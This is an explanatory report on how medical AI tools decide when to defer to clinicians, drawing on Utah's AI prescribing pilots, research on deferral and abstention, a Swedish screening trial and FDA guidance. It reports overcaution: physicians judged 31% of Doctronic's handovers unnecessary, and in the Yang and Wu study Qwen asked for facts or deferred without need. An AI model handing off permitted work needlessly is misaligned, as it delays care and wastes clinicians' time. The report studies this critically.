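Whether the radiologist should read every film depends on how common the disease is. If a missed obstruction counts as 100 units, a needless operation as 20 and each reading as 1, reading only the flagged films at the referral hospital adds up to 3,400 units of harm and cost, while reading every film adds up to 2,800. At the general practice, where only 20 in 1,000 dogs have an obstruction, the totals are 700 and 2,080. Reading only the flagged films is better there, because the radiologist would otherwise have to read 786 more films to look for two missed obstructions, and would raise some false alarms of her own.

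A clinic can do better than either by adding a trigger that does not depend on what the software sees. Suppose that in 60 of the 660 unflagged dogs at the hospital the veterinarian can feel a firm lump in the abdomen, and that 12 of the 20 missed obstructions are among them. Sending those 60 films to the radiologist would find about 11 more obstructions. (The real figure might be lower, since a stone that software overlooks may be hard for a person to see as well.)

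RapidRead's customers can request a radiologist themselves, but the price discourages it. Antech refunds the RapidRead fee, then charges for an ordinary consultation, plus an urgency fee where one applies. The review is therefore free when the software has already found the problem, but not when the clinic's veterinarian suspects that it missed one. Wilson also mentions quality-control reviews by a team of more than 140 radiologists. Those could uncover a miss, though perhaps not before the dog leaves the clinic.

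The triggers do not cover every finding. RapidRead looks for just over 50 abnormalities in the chest, abdomen and limbs, and it does not evaluate the spine. If a dog with belly pain has a fractured vertebra at the edge of the film, the software cannot flag the fracture for anyone to review. Wilson is frank about these limits, and Antech requires hospitals to train staff in when not to use the product.

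### Keeping high-stakes cases away from the tool

A regulator or developer can also confine a tool to decisions where an error would do little harm. Utah has tried this with software that prescribes drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the relevant profession can agree to relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo, and it asks for more evidence as the risk rises, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It has so far excluded emergencies, unstable patients and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them).

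That policy covers severity and reversibility, but it leaves out the harm of waiting for a doctor. In emergencies, the potential losses are high and waiting is most harmful. Keeping the software out is sensible when a doctor is on hand, but in a place without one, the patient may get no timely decision from anyone. Doctronic, the first company in the programme, made a milder version of this point in its application, which said that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of their area.

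Utah has given Nolla Health, a New York company, permission to use AI to write new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reported the approval on 5 October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The patient scans their face with an app and enters a medical history. The software then scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can choose from only eight drugs, all creams or gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The agreement rules out pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The software must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the drugs.

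Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the drugs' worst likely effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That is a good argument about the drugs, but there is also a risk that the patient has a different condition or needs stronger treatment. If the app scores severe acne as moderate, the patient may use an ineffective cream for months, and severe acne can leave permanent scars.

The limits also differ in how well they hold when the software is wrong. The ban on pills holds however the app classifies a face, because pills are not on its list. The limit on severe acne works only if the app detects severe acne, so it has the same weakness as Antech's trigger. The pregnancy limit depends on the patient knowing and reporting that she is pregnant.

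### Loosening review in stages

Nolla and Doctronic both began with a physician approving every prescription, and their agreements allow physicians to review less in later stages. Doctronic's software only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and each renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and a later amendment describe Doctronic's stages, and HealthDay describes Nolla's.

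| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each one before it goes out | At first 250 patients in all, now 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

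The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in Nolla's first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. Review can loosen only after the physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no hard stop "across hundreds of cases". The first stage has 100 patients, which is difficult to reconcile with a requirement for hundreds of cases.

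In terms of the threshold, the early stages are a way to measure the software's error rate while a physician can still catch the errors. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of case the physicians have seen. Doctronic's original list had 192 drugs, so 250 patients came to little more than one per drug. Easy renewals of blood pressure pills would have counted towards letting the AI renew blood thinners unsupervised. The amendment fixed that by requiring the AI to qualify separately for each group of drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

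The final stage worries critics more. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer in April, but it barely addresses what happens once a physician stops reviewing every renewal.

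Sampling measures common errors well but often misses rare ones. Suppose Nolla's app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, and five are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance of containing none of the five. As a partial remedy, the state requires a physician to review every reported adverse event, and a severe one returns the whole system to full review. This works when a patient develops a bad rash and complains, but it is less likely to work when scars build up slowly while a patient uses the wrong cream.

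### Doctronic's escalation rules in use

Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, a renewal can reach a physician in three ways. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can send it back to a physician. The software must also hand over a case when it exceeds set limits on complexity, when facts conflict (for example, a pharmacy database may show a newer prescription at a different dose), or when the patient may be having a complication from the drug.

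In one kind of failure, the software cannot match the patient to the name on the pill bottle, so it declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. This is abstention rather than deferral, because the software withholds an answer without passing the decision to anyone. That gap matters for a patient about to run out of a blood thinner.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab tests. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 69% of the handovers appropriate and 31% too cautious.

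These percentages indicate how well the escalation rules worked. For every 1,000 requests, the AI escalated 280 to physicians, who judged that about 193 needed their attention. It recommended renewing the other 720, but physicians wanted more information on about 65 of them. By the physicians' standard, then, about 258 requests needed a closer look, and the AI escalated three-quarters of them.

The other 65 do no harm while a physician approves every renewal. In the final stage, the same triggers would let them through, and a 5–10% sample would include three to seven of them. Wanting a lab result does not necessarily mean the prescription is dangerous. About three months into the pilot, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rated no disagreement between the AI and a clinician above "minor-to-moderate risk", and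 the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's physicians thought 31% of its handovers were too cautious, and the company may be tempted to reduce that share, since each handover uses a physician's time and makes a patient wait. The state writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases, and its officials have called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Their position is consistent with the threshold, at least for the riskier drugs. If a wrong renewal would do 100 times as much harm as a handover, and the physician would always get it right, handing over is worthwhile whenever the software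 has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, even if up to 98 of every 100 such handovers prove unnecessary. For an allergy tablet, where a mistake might do only twice as much harm as a handover, handing over would be worthwhile only if the software had more than a 50% chance of being wrong.

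## How a tool estimates that it should defer

To apply the deferral threshold, a tool needs the probability that it is wrong about each patient and the probability that the practitioner is. Because nobody can look these up, Utah's companies used fixed rules instead, such as handing over any renewal where the records conflict. Researchers have tried to estimate the probabilities from data. Their simplest methods use only the tool's confidence in its own answer, while others also learn from records of what clinicians got right and wrong.

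### A cut-off on confidence

In selective prediction, a developer chooses a confidence cut-off, and the tool shows only the predictions that meet that cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases for which the tool shows a prediction. Suppose the obstruction software has read 1,000 films (an invented number) whose diagnoses are now known.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Mistakes among films the software keeps | Films for the radiologist |
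|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 0 |
| 70% | 85% | 42 of 850 (5%) | 150 |
| 90% | 60% | 12 of 600 (2%) | 400 |

A higher cut-off lowers the error rate here because most of the mistakes are among the low-confidence answers. If the 90 mistakes were spread evenly across confidence levels, a 70% cut-off would give the radiologist 150 films to read and leave the software's error rate at 9%. If mistakes were more frequent among the confident answers, the films left to the software would have a higher error rate than the whole set.

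The rejected films are also hard to read. The software was wrong on 48 of the 150 films below the 70% cut-off, and a film too blurred for the software may also be too blurred for a radiologist. If she misreads 20% of them, she and the software make 72 mistakes in total, so the overall error rate falls from 9% to about 7%, not to 5%.

For a yes-or-no finding, a common measure of confidence is the distance from an even chance, 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the finding is present. It is 0 at 50% and 0.9 at both 95% and 5%. For a longer list of diagnoses, developers often use entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the software spreads its probability evenly over the list.

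When a tool defers without explanation, the practitioner learns only that the case is hard. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested "guided deferral", in which the software also passes on its reasoning. A language model read written reports of lower-spine MRI scans and classified whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels. When its confidence was low, it handed over the report with its estimate, its best argument for the narrowing being present and its best argument against.

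The model was asked to write down the probability, and a small classifier was trained to compute it from the model's internal activity. The written numbers differed from the true frequencies by 27 percentage points on average, and the classifier's by 1. However, about 95% of the answers were "absent", so a method could score well by being right about the easy negatives. On a measure that gives the rarer scores more weight, the gaps were 23 and 8 points. The classifier was still clearly better, but a developer who can only read a model's text cannot use it.

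Strong and colleagues then gave the 30 most uncertain questions, about 5% of the test set, to 20 researchers with biomedical training but no expertise in spinal disorders. Each person answered first and saw the model's reasons only if the two answers differed. All 20 answered more questions correctly with the guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. One gap in the design is that participants who made the same mistake as the model never saw its reasons. The questions were also about the wording of reports, so we can infer little from the result about specialists reading scans.

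### A list of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list, and makes the list long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For the obstruction software, it could work like this:

1. The developer collects several hundred films that the software was not trained on and whose diagnoses are known.
2. For each film, the developer subtracts from 1 the probability that the software gave to the true diagnosis. An obstruction that the software rated at 85% scores 0.15. A case of pancreatitis that it rated at 10% scores 0.90.
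3. The developer finds the score that 90% of the films do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new film, the tool lists every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

The Labrador's film had obstruction at 60%, an inflamed stomach at 25% and pancreatitis at 10%, so the tool would list the first two. A clearer film with obstruction at 93% would get a list of one. If new films resemble the ones in step 1, then

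P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 0.9.

This holds even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated, because poor software produces longer lists. A clinic would do better to hand over only the cases where the listed diagnoses call for different treatments, rather than every case with more than one diagnosis. For example, a list of "inflamed stomach, pancreatitis" leaves the diagnosis open, but neither condition usually needs surgery.

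The guarantee covers the average over all patients, so, like a tool's overall accuracy, it can hide poor results for a small group, such as cats, or for short lists. Suppose half the lists have a single entry, which is right 85% of the time, and the longer lists contain the right answer 95% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the clinic acts without a second opinion only on the single entries, which are wrong 15% of the time rather than the advertised 10%.

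The guarantee also no longer holds when the patients or equipment change. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a paper on confidence in medical image models, cites a 2023 study as showing that conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear when clinical data shift. A clinic that replaces its X-ray machine would need to repeat the first three steps, and a clinic that sees rabbits would need X-rays of rabbits. The 90% is also not weighted by stakes, so a list that omits a fatal obstruction counts the same as one that omits an upset stomach.

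### Learning who is more likely to be right

Learning to defer takes into account the clinician's error rate, which a confidence cut-off and a conformal list both leave out. Strong and colleagues trace the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020. It requires records of cases that both the software and a clinician have judged and whose true answer is known. A second model, here called the router, learns from these records which cases to pass to a clinician.

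In the simplest version, the loss on each training case is

loss = (1 − r) × [software wrong] + r × ([clinician wrong] + c).

Here r is 1 if the router defers and 0 if it does not, each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of asking the clinician. Only one half of the formula counts for any given case, so the router minimises the average loss by choosing the half with the smaller expected value. The best possible rule is therefore to defer when

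P(clinician right on this case) − c > P(software right on this case).

If consulting the clinician has no drawbacks, the router should defer whenever the clinician is more likely than the software to be right. This is the threshold from the previous section, with all errors treated as equally harmful. By this rule, a cut-off based only on the software's confidence can defer too often or too rarely. If the software has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred film and the radiologist has a 55% chance, the software should keep it. If the software has a 95% chance and the radiologist has a 99% chance, the film should go to the radiologist, as long as the 4-point gain justifies her time.

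A computer cannot easily train a router on that loss. Training works by small adjustments, and a bracket that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no hint about which small adjustment would help. Researchers therefore substitute a smooth formula. One that Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested has the form

loss = [software right] × ℓ(software) + Σ (1 − cⱼ) × ℓ(clinician j),

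where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the router leans away from the option in parentheses, and cⱼ is the cost of deferring to clinician j on that case. If the software was right, the first term pulls the router towards the software. If a clinician could have settled the case cheaply, that clinician's term pulls it the other way.

By 2023 Google researchers had published a deferral system called CoDoC, which Strong and colleagues cite as evidence that deferring to clinicians can improve both accuracy and efficiency. But research on learning to defer has usually simulated the clinicians, because few datasets record how real ones answered. Sun and colleagues used a dataset of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without advice from software. This let them give the router a third option, sending the X-ray to a radiologist together with the software's advice.

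| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Software alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the software's advice | 92.3% |
| Router with two options (software or radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Router with three options | 97.5% |

The three-option router sent 38% of cases to a human reader. Its high accuracy is hard to interpret because the best router reached 97.5% accuracy using only the name of the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Adding image features did not improve it. In effect, it had learned a table that assigns a reader to each of 14 findings. A hospital could use such a table without software, but the table cannot distinguish a difficult fracture from an easy one.

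The size of the gain is also puzzling. A two-option router could have picked the better of software and radiologist for each finding, yet it gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted a small dataset. They also had to pool the radiologists' answers, because different combinations of up to ten people had read each film. Pooling evens out individual slips, but a hospital at night has one tired radiologist. In two larger datasets, where the software's answers and the effect of its advice were simulated, the three-option router reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-option one. These results support the idea of a third option more than they support any particular figure for the gain.

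Any router of this kind also learns how the clinicians in its records performed. If the hospital hires new radiologists, or its current ones improve, the router will keep sending them cases based on that past performance.

### Hiding doubtful advice

In many clinics, the practitioner decides every case and the tool only advises. In these clinics, the tool can withhold predictions that are probably wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained separate models, called auditors, to spot such predictions. Some auditors predicted whether the main model was wrong, and one predicted whether its uncertainty was high.

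The researchers used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The main model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The table gives the chance that each arrangement ranks a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

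| | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians see all advice | Auditor hides some (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The model was better than the clinicians at triage, so hiding some of its advice lost part of the benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, the auditor hid most of the bad advice from them, but the Boston clinicians would still have done best with no advice at all. A hospital can tell whether an auditor will help only after measuring its own clinicians against the model, the same comparison that learning to defer requires.

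The clinicians' own judgements came from the records, but their reactions to the model were simulated. Brown and colleagues assumed that clinicians always accept a warning about patients who are elderly, take many drugs, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accept 20% of warnings about everyone else. The simulated clinicians also ignored any prediction that was more optimistic than their own. Varying the 20% made little difference, but the simulation leaves out how clinicians respond when there is no warning, which they may take as reassurance. The auditors are also limited because they learned from the main model's mistakes on its training data, where a model usually makes fewer mistakes than on new patients, and perhaps different ones.

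### Language models that answer anyway

A language model could defer by declining to answer, but the models tested in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) seldom did. The researchers deleted the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain". The models rarely chose it, even when the question itself was hidden and they had almost nothing on which to base an answer.

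In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from exam questions, again with an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions they reviewed, but the model abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely abstains without need. But a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The difference between 71% and 78% may be chance, since the percentages fit a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions. Even so, these figures give no evidence that the model was better than chance at choosing when to abstain.

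Larger models and step-by-step reasoning barely helped. Adding the option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the key details did. For a doctor who wants to know that a detail is missing, removing the details should have had the larger effect.

Tang and Chen cite both papers for their statement that abstention is close to unrelated to accuracy. That fairly describes the models' abstentions, but it goes too far if it means that the models contain no usable signal. Machcha and colleagues also computed conformal lists from the probabilities that the models gave to each answer. Longer lists generally went with lower accuracy, although GPT-4.1 was sometimes an exception. The probabilities therefore carried information that the models' abstentions did not reflect. A developer would do better to set a cut-off on those probabilities than to write "say if you are unsure"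 in the instructions. Some vendors make that difficult by withholding the probabilities. OpenAI did not release them for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave those models out.

Abstaining is also a crude response when the problem is a missing fact. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a fluent recommendation for a kind of patient it had never been trained on, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. A thoughtful clinician, he said, would have asked for more information.

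Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models the option to defer. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by showing the models 25%, 50%, 75% and all of each record. In each case, a model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. If it asked, it then had to name a diagnosis or defer. The models were not told how much of the record was missing.

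At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. With the whole record available, Gemini 3.7 Flash named a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen 3.8 27B requested another fact in half the cases, although none was left. GPT 5.6 Terra handed more cases to a clinician than Gemini did. A hospital that changes its supplier could therefore unintentionally change how many patients reach a clinician.

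Yang and Wu then compared the facts Qwen requested with facts drawn at random from the same patient's record. Qwen named a diagnosis more often after receiving a requested fact (68% of the time) than after a random one (57%), but its diagnoses were no more accurate (65% compared with 67%). They also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two options, to decide or abstain. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

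| Qwen's result in 200 cases | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen corrected or handed over 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong, but new wrong diagnoses in other cases offset most of that gain. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses and gained only 16 elsewhere. Clinicians would have had 29 more cases to settle in exchange for two fewer wrong diagnoses. Even if they never made a mistake, that trade would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis did about 15 times as much harm as a handover. Qwen did not yet ask well enough to benefit from an option that is plainly useful to doctors.

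### Confident mistakes about rare conditions

A cut-off fails if the software is confident when it is wrong, and this seems to happen most with uncommon diseases. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that use intensive-care records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions. Their main model combined both sources and ranked patients better than either source alone, scoring 0.739 on the scale in the emergency department table. When the researchers removed its most uncertain predictions and averaged over all possible cut-offs, the score fell to 0.705, so the model's most confident predictions were, on average, less useful than the full set.

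The usual measure of calibration did not reveal the problem, since it showed the model's probabilities differing from the true frequencies by only 2.1 points. The gap was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition, compared with 8.9 among those who did not. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the model is severely miscalibrated for rarer conditions, and they found that the cut-off worked worst for the conditions with the largest gaps.

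The gap is real, but it may reflect the model's inability to tell who is ill rather than miscalibration. Suppose that 7 patients in 100 have a condition and a model gives every patient a 7% chance of having it. Like the software that gave every dog a 20% chance of obstruction, the model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell who is ill. Its estimate is off by 93 percentage points for the seven patients who are ill and by 7 points for the rest. The results for one condition in the study were almost the same. The model that used only the records was off by 0.6 points overall, but by 92 points for patients with the condition and 7 points for those without it.

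The example also shows why the cut-off backfires. A 7% chance is far from 50%, so it counts as a confident "no" under the rule, and the patient stays with the software even if they are ill but look like everyone else. Yet the rule hands over a patient rated at 45%, whom the model had successfully picked out as a likely case.

Training the model to give more weight to rare conditions raised the average score under a cut-off from 0.705 to 0.764, but the improvement for individual conditions was rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error more than doubled. These results all come from one intensive-care dataset. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so a cut-off that works in cardiology needs to be retested before dermatologists use it.

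Tang and Chen think part of the problem is how medical models give their answers. Most write a diagnosis as text, but the probability of the next word is not the probability of a disease. They trained the same small image model in two ways, once to write its answer and once to return a probability for every option. Returning probabilities reduced the average calibration error from 26 points to 8 when classifying images, and from 30 to 1 when looking for findings on chest X-rays, with similar accuracy on both tasks. The second version also learned from far more separate training signals, which Tang and Chen acknowledge could explain some of the improvement. Most findings are absent from most chest X-rays, so the 1-point error may hide the same weakness as the 2.1-point error in intensive care. The probabilities also still have to add up to 100% over the available options, which is why a rabbit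 was given a 96% chance of a dog's obstruction.

For a rare and dangerous disease, a developer can avoid the confidence problem by sorting patients by risk. If a missed cancer is a hundred times as harmful as an extra reading, a patient with a 7% risk should get the extra reading, even if the software assigns a high probability to her being healthy.

A Swedish trial of breast screening tested an arrangement of this kind. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the standard practice. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

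| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the trial's main measure, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with the software, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new arrangement met their criterion for being no worse than the old one. It also found more cancers at screening and took less of the radiologists' time. Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

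The trial is much stronger evidence than a score on stored records because it measured what happened to patients when software directed the radiologists' attention. But the software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the extra sensitivity. The sorting also left a wide margin for error, because a woman whose cancer got a low score still had her mammogram read by one radiologist instead of two. A dog whose obstruction falls on the wrong side of a confidence cut-off may have no human reader.

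## What counts as human oversight, and what regulators ask for

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In the last stage of Doctronic's agreement with Utah, a physician will check only a sample of renewals. People call both arrangements human oversight, but the two protect patients very differently.

### Who looks at the case, and when

In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. The obstruction software drafts a report on the Labrador, and the veterinarian looks at the film before signing or changing the draft, so a mistake in the draft affects the dog's care only if she misses it.

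In a looser arrangement, the software acts while a person watches and can step in. It might release a dog's discharge instructions after 15 minutes unless the veterinarian stops them. If she is in surgery for 20 minutes, the dog goes home without her having checked the instructions.

In the loosest form of oversight, no one reviews individual cases. Someone may still read monthly totals, check a sample or answer complaints, but most dogs go home without a veterinarian seeing the X-ray. Utah's middle stage, where a physician reviews every prescription after it has gone out, is slightly stricter. The physician can stop a harmful treatment early but can't prevent the first dose.

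People often call the first arrangement "human in the loop". AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, considers that phrase widely endorsed but poorly defined, and its 2026 proposals split the idea into four loops:

- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to build and refine the tool.
- The clinical loop covers who prompts the tool, who reads its output, and whether they accept, change or override it.
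- In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to use, and on what evidence.
- In the learning loop, someone tracks the tool's performance after its release, manages updates and takes responsibility when the model changes.

Approving a tool's output, watching it and not reviewing it are all choices about the clinical loop. AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because clinicians have limited information in any one encounter and are trained in medicine, not computing. It wants developers to disclose the source and limits of their training data and to label tools with indications and contraindications, as drug makers do. It also wants people, not just a second AI, to review a tool's explanations.

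AMIA asks for more oversight where the potential harm is greater, and for the strictest regulation of tools that act without a clinician. It adds that tools whose output passes through a clinician are generally seen as lower risk, but this holds only if the clinician catches mistakes. If the clinician approves almost everything, patients face about the same error rate as they would with an autonomous tool, even though the tool is regulated less strictly.

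### Signatures and monitoring

A signature records who accepted responsibility for a decision. Oversight also requires that the signer have the information, time and authority to decide differently. If a veterinarian signs 200 reports without opening the films, the clinic's files look the same as if she had read every film.

*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025), advice from CPSA, the body that regulates physicians in Alberta, Canada, says that doctors should review and verify AI output and remain fully accountable for every clinical decision. This makes clear who is accountable but does not give doctors a way to verify a recommendation.

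A clinic needs someone to check the software's result in each case and someone to monitor its error rate over time. Suppose a new X-ray machine causes the obstruction software to miss 20% of obstructions instead of 10%. A general practice that sees 20 obstructed dogs a year would then have about four misses instead of two. Its veterinarians could easily attribute these to chance, since the practice would have had a 13% chance of four or more misses even if nothing had changed. If 100 such practices bought the same machine and pooled their records, they would see annual misses rise from about 200 to 400, which chance could not explain. But the pooled figures would come too late to help the dogs whose obstructions were missed.

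### The American test for exempt software

The United States treats a practitioner's ability to check a tool as one reason to leave the tool unregulated. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it reads that law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. A software function escapes device regulation under this exclusion only if it meets all four criteria:

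1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
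4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the developer may first need FDA clearance or approval, depending on the software's risk class. Some low-risk devices need neither.

The first criterion rules out any program that checks a CT scan for a bowel obstruction, however well it explains its answer, but a program that works from the radiologist's written report can pass. Repeated measurements also count as a pattern, so software may use a single laboratory blood glucose result but not the stream of readings from a sensor worn on the arm.

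The second criterion used to depend on whether clinicians normally discussed the information with each other or with patients. The FDA relaxed this in 2026, and less familiar information now qualifies if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care.

Software that advises patients or their carers fails the third criterion, which covers only advice to professionals. Software that issues a specific output or directive also fails it, and the main dispute over the guidance was about this exclusion.

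### When the software gives one answer

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA classed software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list. The FDA still holds that a specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, or name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A program that used symptoms and blood tests to estimate a 60% chance of obstruction and a 25% chance of an inflamed stomach would presumably have to show both.

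*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, describes single-answer software as potentially exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who read the text more closely in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the software is still a device, which the FDA has chosen not to regulate but could decide to later. For now, the result is the same for developers and patients under either reading, and the software gets no outside check before its release.

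Developers had pressed for looser rules since 2022. National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026) reports that an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind its 2022 guidance. The agency refused in January 2025, then conceded some of the same points a year later. Senator Bill Cassidy also objected that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

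Supporters of the change argue that a doctor must still decide whether a single recommendation suits the patient. They are right that a list does not guarantee independent judgement, since a developer could have satisfied the old rule by adding two poor options to a good one. But a genuine list shows the doctor the other options the software evaluated, which a single recommendation leaves out.

The critics worry about patient safety. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patients, particularly with risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The agency also changed its policy without inviting public comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) suggests that opponents could challenge the guidance in court for that reason.

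Arnold & Porter also points out that the FDA never defines "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review notes that the agency doesn't say how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. In practice the developer makes that judgement first. The judgement is especially unreliable when evidence is thin, since a treatment may seem to have no alternatives only because nobody has studied them.

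### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of useful oversight. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers tell practitioners:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be;
- how it works in general, what data lie behind it and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely;
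- what it knows and does not know about this patient, such as a missing or unexpected test result.

Developers may use another approach if it also allows independent review. Those who keep an algorithm secret should still explain the basis of its advice.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor can check. In the first, software ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer using a database of clinical studies. The doctor can open the full study reports, see how large and well designed each study was, and find the studies that best match the patient. The screen also gives the basis for the ranking and the drugs' warnings, and the software is exempt from regulation as a device. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in a similar way, but the developer withholds the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies or the warnings. The FDA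 considers this software a device, even if its ranking is just as good.

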